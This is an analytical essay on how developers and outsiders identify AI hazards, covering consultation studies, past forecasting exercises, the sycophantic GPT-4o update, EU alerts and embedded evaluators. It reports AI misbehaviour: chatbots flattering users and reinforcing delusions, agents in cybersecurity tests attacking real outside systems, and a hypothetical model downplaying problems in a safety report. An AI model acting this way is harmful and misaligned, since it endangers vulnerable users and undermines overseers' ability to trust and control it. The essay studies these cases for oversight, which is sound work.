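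A single "no" is weak evidence in groups this small. If 3% of people would mention a certain harm, the chance that none of 41 content creators mentions it is 0.97⁴¹, or about 29%. A more telling difference is that harm to well-being was prevalent in the news consumers' stories but marginal in those of the other two groups. Some of these stories involved depression, or suicide after online harassment with fake images.

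The technology workers are the closest group here to an internal team, and they paid less attention to users' mental health than consumers did. But they were survey participants who worked in IT, and many may never have worked on an AI product. Kieslich and colleagues also asked them to write about technology developers, while consumers were asked to write about people reading the news, which may explain some of the difference. Asking technology workers to write about a news reader could test this.

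Kieslich and colleagues say the stories added the economic position and moral dilemmas of media workers to what earlier expert lists had covered. In one story, a journalist must choose between using an unreliable AI system and spending longer on research. Experts had already listed job losses and misinformation, but the story connects them by showing how someone afraid of losing a job might publish something false. This is a new route to a known harm, and it suggests a different remedy, since a more accurate model wouldn't remove the pressure to publish quickly.

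*Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) applies the same method to law. It collected 100 stories about AI in legal disputes, 25 each from EU citizens, US citizens, EU legal professionals and US legal professionals. The paper notes that the EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI by judges as high-risk, but not its use by lawyers or citizens. The high-risk category would therefore not cover a tenant's use of a chatbot, even if its bad advice led the tenant to miss a deadline. Citizens are well placed to describe such cases, because many of them may well ask a chatbot about a dispute with a landlord but will never go before a judge.

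### Harms that take months to notice

People who use a system every day can report what has happened to them instead of imagining it. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), researchers followed the use of RadPlan, an AI tool for planning radiation treatment, for 12 months. They held five workshops and 24 interviews with cancer doctors, physicists, hospital administrators and the dosimetrists who help plan the treatment.

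Early on, the staff drew stick figures of "a day with RadPlan", marking what had become easier and which judgements still felt human. Later they returned to their drawings. They also listed questions they wished somebody had asked before the tool arrived, about their craft, keeping up their skills and their freedom to make decisions. The researchers describe a shift from early optimism to effects without obvious symptoms, then to chronic harms and worries about professional identity.

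A single workshop in the first month would mostly have recorded the optimism. The staff could say which skills were at risk in their own work and when they began to notice. They didn't discover a new kind of harm, because people have worried for decades about losing skills through automation.

The workshops also served to develop the researchers' own framework for "dignified" work with AI. Participants may have talked more about identity and craft because those topics interested the researchers. A comparison with a department that didn't use RadPlan would help show how much of the change was due to the tool.

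### Is consultation only for show?

Critics of consultation say that companies usually release the product unchanged after a workshop, because they ask for input too late and choose the questions themselves.

According to Kieslich and colleagues' study of legal disputes, neither the AI Act nor the voluntary risk framework of the US standards institute NIST contains a binding requirement to involve lay people or vulnerable groups in risk assessment. They cite earlier criticism that companies look mainly at risks they identified at the start and can address fairly easily. If so, a company may hear a warning about inequality but keep working on easier problems, such as fixing a filter.

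In October 2025, staff of OpenAI and Google joined children's organisations, UNICEF, the French government and young people at the Paris Peace Forum to discuss AI that behaves like a person. According to *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), the organisers wanted to know whether an existing agenda would hold up in different countries. They structured the discussion around three of its elements: children's rights, human-like behaviour as a source of risk, and a focus on how models behave instead of on types of content. Participants could say where the agenda needed changing. This is a reasonable way to improve a policy proposal, but it isn't a product review, and a teenager with a quite different worry would have had to raise it outside the set topics.

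People consulted in a company's offices may also hesitate to criticise its products. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) describes five workshops that researchers held between March 2024 and January 2025 on how generative AI helps both attackers and the people who protect users online. The participants came from 15 countries, met in Google's offices and knew that Google was involved.

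*Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) questions the assumptions behind Democratic Inputs, an OpenAI project on public participation in AI. It proposes working with small, specific communities, producing something other than principles, and putting discovery ahead of consensus. This seems right if the aim is to find hazards, because people may agree that AI should be fair without naming any way in which it isn't. In a small pilot for this approach, teachers in Kolkata asked GPT to write multiple-choice questions, a task where teachers can see whether any of the answers are wrong.

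The criticism that consultation comes too late is only partly fair. The hospital staff's questions came too late for the launch of RadPlan, but another hospital could ask them before buying a similar tool. Some harms can't be reported before release because they take months to develop. Developers therefore need to consult people before release and again after they have had time to experience the product's effects.

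Early consultation doesn't guarantee useful results either. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) describes UK workshops with 60 learners and 34 teachers, held during work on an AI model for education. Participants warned that learners might become dependent on AI and lose their autonomy. The concern was sensible, but general and already familiar. Developers could have got more from it by asking the teachers how they would recognise a dependent pupil, then testing for those signs.

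A company could respond to this criticism by publishing a record like the one OpenAI published for the gpt-oss reviewers. The record would need to cover patients, parents and charities, and show whether each hazard they raised was already on the company's list. Others could then judge whether the company had learned anything from them.

### Do lay people repeat what is in the news?

The opposite complaint is that companies would learn little even if they listened, because lay people mostly repeat what they have read. The 2023 study of stories about the news provides some evidence for this, as all three groups wrote about fake news and job losses. Kieslich and colleagues find this unsurprising because both were prominent in public debate. They also link the absence of environmental harm from the stories to research showing that the public and the media paid little attention to it at the time.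 The study's instructions may have contributed by directing people towards the media.

Researchers sometimes give participants the familiar ideas. Participants in that study read that generative AI has problems with accuracy, attribution and bias before they wrote their stories, and inaccuracy was then one of the most common themes. The Global AI Dialogues used actual news reports. But starting without any material may not help, because Zhou and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who do so tire themselves out on obvious risks first.

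But readers, writers and technology workers named different harms, which suggests that they weren't only repeating the news. Where people live also seems to matter. Kieslich and colleagues noticed that some Polish participants linked AI disinformation to Russia's war against Ukraine. The researchers call this observation anecdotal, and it may reflect a difference in news coverage as much as in experience, since Poles also read a great deal about the war.

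A hazard can be widely reported in the news and still be missing from a developer's list, as fake nudes were from most safety frameworks. News reports can also be good evidence of harm. Since June 2023, more than 25 volunteers have worked on a new classification of harms, informed by over 1,500 incidents and issues in the public AIAAIC database. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) says the database draws on an estimated 10,000 or more media, research, legal and other reports. The volunteers needed a new classification partly because generative AI and emotion recognition had brought harms that the old one handled badly.

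Organisers could learn more by following up with participants to ask how they know about a problem. Some may have read about it in an article that the developer's staff could have found themselves. But a participant who says "it happened to my mother" may be the only source, and the developer should ask what happened next.

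## Did earlier exercises name the AI hazards that later appeared?

Lists of AI hazards from 2017 or 2019 are a better test of foresight than lists from 2026, because the people who made them had much less news about AI's dangers to draw on. Three exercises published lists that can now be compared with events: a workshop in Oxford in 2017, another at University College London (UCL) in 2019, and an expert group that the OECD set up in 2023.

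The two workshops did well at anticipating AI fraud, where criminals were already doing something similar without AI. But none of the three lists specifically named chatbots that reinforce delusions, or AI agents that break into real computers during a test. A psychiatrist working alone had warned that chatbots could reinforce delusions.

An entry counts as a hit if it described roughly who would do what with AI and somebody later did it. An entry that hasn't come true stays open until its time limit passes. An entry so broad that almost any news would confirm it isn't scored.

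### The Oxford workshop of 2017

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to harm people. The report grew out of a two-day workshop. On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, focusing on neglected risks, and participants then discussed possible attacks and defences in smaller groups. On the second day, some participants voted on which defences seemed most useful and practical. The organisers combined the discussion notes with further research and sent a draft to all attendees.

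Seven of the 36 participants named in the report worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Google or Microsoft, so the exercise can't show that outsiders found hazards that developers had missed.

The report lists 19 scenarios. Eight concern digital attacks, such as automated hacking and poisoned training data. Five are physical, including swarms of armed robots, and six are political, including mass surveillance and personalised disinformation.

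The clearest successful forecast was a warning that chatbots might win people's trust through long conversations and eventually "masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". Lawal and Jones, in *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, describe a fraud in Hong Kong in which an employee transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of senior executives. Romance scammers also use language models to write persuasive messages and keep up conversations with several victims in different languages.

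Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, a period that ended in early 2023. The Hong Kong fraud became public about a year later. Someone scoring strictly by that deadline would have recorded a false alarm in 2023 and had to withdraw it in 2024.

In another scenario, a cleaning robot follows a finance ministry's own robots into the building and kills the minister with a hidden bomb. There is no well-known case of a similar attack. Brundage and colleagues said their scenarios were illustrations, not definitive forecasts. If that is a reason not to count the robot as a false alarm, it is also a reason to give them less credit for the video call.

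Even a prediction with a date can be hard to check. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. They knew of no publicly documented attack of this kind at the time, but noted that investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or an AI system was behind a malicious email.

### UCL's ranking of 20 crimes

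In February 2019, UCL's Dawes Centre for Future Crime brought together 31 people for two days. Fourteen came from universities, ten from the public sector (including the police and defence) and seven from companies. The organisers gave them possible crimes collected from research, news and fiction, and participants could add their own.

Working in six groups, they wrote the crimes on sticky notes and arranged them on a grid of seven columns, with room for 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 notes. This layout makes a group decide which crimes stand out, without spending long on the ones in the middle. Each group filled in four grids: for harm to victims (*h*), profit to the criminal (*p*), how achievable the crime was (*a*) and how difficult it would be to defeat (*d*). The organisers averaged and standardised the results, then calculated

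severity = the smaller of (a + d) and (h + p)

The first sum indicates how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second indicates how bad the result would be. Both must be high for a crime to rank near the top. If a crime scores 1 for both *a* and *d*, but −1.5 for *h* and −0.5 for *p*, its severity is −2, however easy it is to commit.

| Level of concern | Crimes |
|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation; driverless vehicles as weapons; tailored phishing; disrupting AI-controlled systems; large-scale blackmail; AI-written fake news |
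| Medium | Military robots; fraudulent "AI" products; data poisoning; learning-based cyberattacks; autonomous attack drones; shutting people out of online services; tricking face recognition; manipulating markets |
| Low | Exploiting biased algorithms; burglar robots; evading AI detection; AI-written fake reviews; AI-assisted stalking; forged art and music |

Impersonation ranked highest overall, and later events have supported that ranking. Greatrix explains in *AI enabled future crime* that the participants imagined criminals posing as someone's child on a video call to get money. Criminals in Mexico had already tried this with actors. The participants were less accurate about who would lose the most money. They expected individuals to be easier targets than institutions, but the victim in the Hong Kong case was a company.

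Two other highly ranked crimes have appeared in slightly different forms. The participants expected phishers, who pose as a trusted party, to use AI to find the most effective wording. Romance scammers now test phrasings in much the same way. The participants also expected blackmailers to search large collections of personal data for secrets, and perhaps to fabricate evidence. Lawal and Jones report that blackmailers make fake explicit images of children from innocent photographs, so they don't need to find a secret.

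The participants ranked driverless vehicles as weapons high on the list because they thought such attacks would be harmful and achievable, although barriers and traffic restrictions would help to stop them. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but there is no well-known case of a terrorist using one as a weapon. The exercise covered the 15 years to 2034, so it is too early to judge this prediction.

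Burglar robots would enter through a letterbox or cat flap and fetch the keys. Participants ranked them low because the robots would help with only small, local crimes, and a cage behind the letterbox would stop them. The low rank looks right, since burglar robots don't seem to have become a significant problem.

The low rank of AI-assisted stalking is more doubtful. Greatrix says the participants recognised that it could be extremely damaging to individuals, but thought it could not operate at scale. Its spread is hard to measure, because a stalker who uses software to read a victim's posts may leave the same traces as one who reads them himself. But fake sexual images show that abuse aimed at one person can become widespread, because someone can make images of one victim after another and others can copy the method. A ranking that gives less weight to harm because it happens to one person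 at a time will underrate this kind of abuse.

The organisers published the low-ranking crimes as well as the high-ranking ones, whereas conservation scanners rarely publish the issues they reject. Participants judged how much to worry about each crime, not only how likely it was, so checking which crimes occurred is not enough to test the ranking. This is why exploiting biased algorithms ranked low even though it was already widespread. A proper test would need estimates of the harm each crime has caused since 2019.

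The simple assumption that AI would make existing online frauds cheaper to commit might also have done nearly as well. It would have left out the burglar robots and predicted the impersonation, the tailored messages and much of the blackmail.

### The OECD's ten priority risks

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, had more than 65 specialists in its Expert Group on AI Futures by June 2024. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, led it with Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German chancellery.

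The OECD's (2024) summary of the group's second meeting describes how the group ranked risks. Staff compiled 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 policies from research, earlier discussions and members' suggestions. Members then scored each item from 0 to 10 for how important it was that governments focus on it, and again for how much a group of like-minded governments could do about it. Staff also calculated how much members disagreed.

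By the June 2024 meeting, according to the OECD (2024), the list contained 38 risks. The final report, the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, discusses ten:

- sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation and disinformation
- races between companies or countries
- AI systems with objectives that don't match what people want
- concentration of power
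- accidents in critical systems
- invasive surveillance
- governments unable to keep up with the technology
- systems whose decisions nobody can explain
- growing inequality

All of these are difficult to score. The OECD's summary article *AI's potential futures* describes all ten as "present today", so they weren't predictions of something new. They are also very broad. Any serious cyberattack that used AI would confirm the first, and it is hard to imagine what could prove the last wrong within a few years. A list like this may help ministers set priorities, but it contains few, if any, real forecasts.

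At the second meeting, some members remarked that people are biased towards what they already know, and that the early results showed this bias. In June 2024 one member suggested that the group consider "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve greatly while familiar problems remain. The idea was promising because the chatbots later involved in cases of delusion fit this description. They were fluent and very popular, but still made things up and agreed with their users too readily.

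The OECD also planned a forecasting exercise to compare experts' probabilities with those of superforecasters. Anyone can later check forecasts that give an event, for example, a 20% chance of happening by a certain date, unlike a hazard listed only as "manipulation and disinformation".

### Chatbots that reinforce delusions

In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to them. His warning did not come from a panel or workshop. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he had tried ChatGPT and had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for such people.

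*ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) summarises Østergaard's argument that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, might set off psychosis in vulnerable people, particularly if the chatbot confirmed their far-fetched ideas. Østergaard gave imaginary examples, such as a person who believes a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot, and another who believes they have devised a plan with ChatGPT to save the planet. There were no verified cases at the time.

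This is much more specific than anything on the OECD's list. It identifies who is at risk, what might happen to them and why, and it could have turned out wrong.

Part of AI psychosis was also fairly easy to predict. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that in different decades, patients have believed that radio, television or websites were sending them personal messages. A psychiatrist could have replaced the radio with the latest technology and predicted that some patients would believe a chatbot was spying on them. The idea that a chatbot might confirm a delusion is more original, because a radio can't respond to what a listener believes.

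In 2025, newspapers began to report cases, including that of Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who spent up to 16 hours a day talking to ChatGPT. Dolan writes that it allegedly told him he was one of a group of souls sent to wake people from a false world, and encouraged him to stop taking medication. The hypothetical psychiatric nurse from an earlier section would have recognised the problem. Some of the cases in the press ended in deaths. Østergaard also received messages from users and their relatives.

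Better evidence came from the health records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. Researchers found more than 180 notes that mentioned chatbots, as The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?* reports. They identified 38 patients whose use of chatbots might have harmed their mental health, most commonly by worsening or strengthening delusions. The study can't show how common the problem is, because clinicians won't always have asked about chatbots or written down the answer. It also can't show that the chatbots caused the harm, since someone who is becoming ill may start to use a chatbot more. Østergaard led the study, so he was helping to judge whether his own prediction had come true.

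Østergaard told his university that he was quite certain of a causal link, but that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" until somebody tested it. His follow-up editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (Østergaard, 2025), describes a move from guesswork to emerging cases. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) offers a provisional explanation, suggesting that a user's vulnerabilities and habits combine with the chatbot's tendency to flatter and to invent facts.

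The warning about delusions counts as a correct prediction, even though the cause remains uncertain. Reports have also linked chatbots to suicide, but the warning shouldn't count as predicting that too just because both harms concern mental health.

A year after the editorial, OpenAI's safety framework still didn't name the hazard. The closest of its four categories was persuasion, but a test of whether a model can change people's political opinions wouldn't show whether it agrees with whatever they already believe. Staff may have thought of the hazard anyway, since OpenAI was by then planning to study the related problem of emotional reliance.

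### Sexualised images of real people

It is harder to credit forecasters with predicting fake sexual images, because these appeared almost as soon as the technology did. The word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone who, in late 2017, posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. Somebody may have predicted this earlier, but it was already in the news when the Oxford report came out in February 2018.

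All three exercises named fake video, but their examples mostly involved other victims. In the Oxford scenario, fake videos show state leaders making inflammatory comments. UCL's main examples are fraud and videos that discredit public figures, and the OECD's is political campaigns. An internal team that read only these examples might have tested whether its image generator would depict a president, without testing what it would do with a photograph of a schoolgirl.

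The problem has since grown. Lawal and Jones describe a study that collected 3,512 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse from a single dark web forum. The researchers judged 90% of them realistic enough to be assessed under the same law as real images. People quickly adapted openly released image generators, such as early versions of Stable Diffusion, to produce this material.

The Philippine Star's *AI risks include child porn, existential threats* (2025) reports that by early 2025 a major expert review had included non-consensual intimate imagery on an international list of AI risks, alongside cybercrime and biological threats. Safety frameworks still tended to omit it, but another horizon scan would have added little because the risk was already public knowledge.

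### AI agents that left their tests

In 2026, AI agents from several developers entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In some cases, including Irregular's exercises, the agents had internet access by mistake.

The general danger was well known. Brundage and colleagues predicted more sophisticated automated hacking. They distinguished deliberate misuse, their subject, from research on AI systems that cause unintended harm. They cited a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others as a source on flaws in the goals of autonomous systems. Amodei attended the Oxford workshop as an OpenAI employee, so at least one developer received this warning through its own staff.

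None of the three exercises described the way it happened, in which an agent trying to complete a hacking test reaches a computer that isn't part of the test and attacks that too. The OECD's entry on AI with the wrong objectives might cover this, but the example in its summary article is a program that learns to discriminate when it reads job applications. Checking for that kind of discrimination would not have shown whether a test was properly isolated.

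Developers' frameworks already included cyberattacks, which would have led a team to measure how well its model could hack. These incidents happened during tests of that kind. But the entry wouldn't necessarily have led anyone to ask what the model might do if the test environment leaked. By the rule used earlier, the incidents were a new route to a harm already on the list. The developers' security engineers may have had a separate list that included leaks, but the hazard also involves an agent that keeps attacking once it is outside.

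### How the brief decides what a group can find

Two of the three hazards lay outside what the workshops had set out to study.

| Hazard | Oxford, 2017 | UCL, 2019 | OECD's ten risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that reinforce delusions | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Within its scope, not named |
| Sexualised images of real people | Fake video named, with state leaders as the example | Fake video named, mainly for fraud and politics | Fake video named, with politics as the example |
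| Agents that enter real systems during tests | Outside its scope, though it named automated hacking | Outside its scope | Covered only by broad entries |

The delusions fell outside the scope of both the Oxford and UCL exercises, so they should not count as a miss for either. Brundage and colleagues considered only cases where somebody uses or compromises an AI system to undermine someone else's security, and UCL asked about crime, but a chatbot can flatter an ill person without any criminal being involved. A developer who relied on the two reports would still have had a gap. Every exercise has to limit its subject, so a developer should check whether several exercises share the same limits, just as it would check whether two lists came from the same taxonomy.

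Another likely reason is that the exercises gave priority to events with wide effects. UCL's organisers noticed that participants ranked severe harm to one person below lesser harm to many. Yet a popular product can harm many people separately. Dolan gives an estimate of 100 million monthly ChatGPT users in January 2023. If a chatbot with that many users seriously harmed one in 100,000 each month, it would harm 1,000 people a month, most of whom would never hear of each other.

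### Why old warnings look better afterwards

Anyone who searches old documents after an incident will probably find something that seems to predict it. At the OECD meeting in June 2024, for example, one participant raised the possibility of AI "interfering with human minds and thinking". Someone looking for a warning about delusions could count this as one, but the participant was worried about privacy in relation to implants, wearable sensors, and systems that infer thoughts from what people write or say.

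The chance of finding such a match grows with the length of the list. If each entry has an independent probability *q* of seeming to fit a given incident, the chance that at least one of *n* entries will seem to fit is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With *q* at 5%, the chance is 40% for a list of ten risks and 86% for a list of 38. An organisation could therefore appear to have better foresight just by publishing a longer list. Any count of hits should be reported with the number of false alarms and of entries too vague to score.

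Lone specialists also benefit from hindsight because their successes get more attention than their failures. Dolan wrote about Østergaard because his warning seemed to have come true. Journalists have little reason to revisit the many other warnings about chatbots that specialists published in 2023. Suppose there were 500 of them, each with a 2% chance of coming true. About ten would come true, and the ten specialists behind them would look perceptive. Østergaard gave a mechanism as well as an outcome, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But his success is weak evidence of how often a psychiatrist's gut feeling is right. Workshops that publish their whole list have an advantage here, because readers can also see the warnings that failed.

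Two people could make the scoring fairer by dividing the work. One could read an old list without looking at any incidents and write down what would have to happen for each entry to count as correct. The other could then compare these descriptions with a set of incidents, half real and half invented. If the invented incidents matched the list nearly as often as the real ones, the matches would be little evidence that the list had anticipated real hazards.

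## What happens after an outsider reports a hazard?

Østergaard published his warning about chatbots and delusions in a psychiatry journal, and a year later OpenAI's safety framework still didn't name the hazard. A correct warning changes little unless it reaches someone who believes it, notices that no existing test or policy covers the hazard, and has the authority to add one. If the outsider works under contract, the company may also decide how much of the warning others can read.

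### Who can add a hazard to the list?

Developers write little in their safety frameworks about what happens after an outsider reports a hazard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because they name a few risk categories in advance and define no process for noticing others. The median score for risk identification as a whole was 16%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 47%.

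These scores measure what companies promise, and some companies may do more in practice. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, says in its framework that external experts helped draw up its list. Such a statement is the weakest of the four grades of evidence described earlier.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and leave it unclear who has the final say. Someone with a hazard to report can't tell who would decide what to do about it. The researchers add that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened promise. If the log also recorded who proposed each change, it would show whether outsiders contributed to the sections on manipulation that several developers added in 2025.

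Outside reviewers can get a developer to revise its reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. For this work, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

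A later review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's internal report from August. According to an article by the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or training. They recommended that Anthropic add to its list of risks a route in which AI undermines the company's own decisions about safety. For example, a model that helps to write a safety report might play down a problem with its successor.

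This case is better evidence than most because it has a dated document, a specific omission and an outsider who pointed it out. It falls short of the best grade because no incident or test has confirmed that the omitted route is real. The route is also a new way to reach a known harm, since the whole section was about misalignment, and Anthropic's staff may have considered it and left it out. The reviewers can only recommend the change, and Anthropic decides whether to make it.

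### How OpenAI overruled its testers in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company received a warning and released the update anyway.

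Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, along with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results with those of the old one. The scores were generally good and the users seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the model, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

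The testers were staff, whom OpenAI describes as "internal experts" and "experienced model designers". It doesn't mention outsiders testing this update. OpenAI uses external red teams for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, and it had expected this update to be fairly subtle. So this case doesn't show a company ignoring outsiders. But the decision-makers would have weighed an outsider's hunch against the same good scores, and they would have known the outsider less well than their own testers.

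The warning was also vague. Nobody had asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Someone could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, then had other people rate those conversations without knowing which version of the model had produced them. That might have produced evidence of a problem within a day or two.

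The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the trial with users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and one change in the update was to train the model partly on the same ratings. A model trained to win approval would score well in such a trial. Other causes may have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said that the update launched with a system message (the standing instructions a model receives) that had unintended effects.

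OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy for a while, and the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages it. But OpenAI didn't test new versions for it before releasing them. If a hazard counts as listed only when its entry leads to a check, sycophancy was unlisted.

OpenAI's handling of emotional reliance had stalled at a similar point. The company said in 2024 that it would study the issue, and by May 2025 it had research under way, but it had not made the results part of its process for approving releases.

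Two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over a model's behaviour even when the metrics look good. It also said it might sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, which would give some outsiders an earlier chance to object.

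### Alerting the European Union

If a developer doesn't act on a report, the outsider might try a regulator. The EU's AI Act set up a scientific panel that can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 90*. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.

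An alert must include at least a point of contact at the company, a description of the relevant facts, the panel's reasons for sending it, and anything else the panel considers relevant. The panel can include information it gathered on its own initiative, so it doesn't have to wait for the developer to supply evidence.

After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission may use its powers to assess the matter. These include demanding documents, evaluating the model and asking the company to reduce the risk. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to use them. But a developer that has signed the Code of Practice must consider relevant information from the panel when it compiles its list of risks, so a single warning could affect several companies' lists.

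"Reason to suspect" is a suitably low standard for new hazards, which rarely come with proof. The requirement of a "concrete identifiable risk" may be harder to meet, particularly for harms that arise from how people use chatbots in general. The psychiatric nurse would need to link the patients' behaviour to a particular model and persuade the panel that the problem mattered across the EU. Article 90 gives the nurse no right to an answer, and only the panel can send an alert.

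According to the European Commission, the panel has 60 members, who serve renewable 24-month terms. Most work in universities, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research or civil society. They were chosen for expertise in subjects such as testing models, cyberattacks and measuring computing power, so they are better able to recognise a model that evades its monitors than a change in how patients take their medicine.

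On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The Commission updated its description of the panel's work on 5 November and mentions no alert in it. This is only weak evidence that the panel hasn't sent one, because Article 90 doesn't require anyone to publish an alert.

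### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, most outsiders tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which nobody can check by chatting with the finished model. For example, a tester can't learn that way whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model.

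Anthropic and OpenAI have each begun to let assessors work inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to 春夏冬, the six-person team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The exceptions include customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, the internal design of the models. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment.

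OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the four have published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The terms differ in ways that matter to anyone hoping to learn of a new hazard.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
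|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | Risk levels, incidents and safeguards | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone could detect it | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| What the company can withhold | Information in categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |
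| What the assessor can disclose about limits | What access it received | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions |

The other two organisations are METR and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for misaligned behaviour, including failures that existing tests may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within that run. This is the closest of the four assignments to a search for unlisted hazards. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

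Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. The assessors can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages.

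Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". This seems right, so the limits on talking to employees matter more than they might appear to. An assessor with a list of questions can ask for the right documents, but finding a hazard that isn't on the list depends more on an engineer happening to mention something odd, and that engineer may not be approved to speak with the assessor. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

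A more basic objection is that these assessors can't restrain the companies at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced the terms, but the terms give METR no power to stop a release.

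Authority matters less for finding hazards than for stopping a company that already knows about one, but social ties may matter more. People who share an office, friends and reading habits with a developer's staff may also share their blind spots, even if they are honest. The assignments also suggest this, since they mostly concern misbehaving models and the systems meant to catch them. None would be likely to find patients who stop taking their medication, except perhaps Transluce's look at tests for manipulation.

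Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee will hear about a problem even if OpenAI's managers would rather it didn't. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. But the terms Transluce has published don't commit OpenAI to answer each finding or to add anything to its list.

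### Secrecy and disclosure

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows the evidence to assessors, who then publish their conclusions. How well this works depends on how much of the evidence the assessors can publish.

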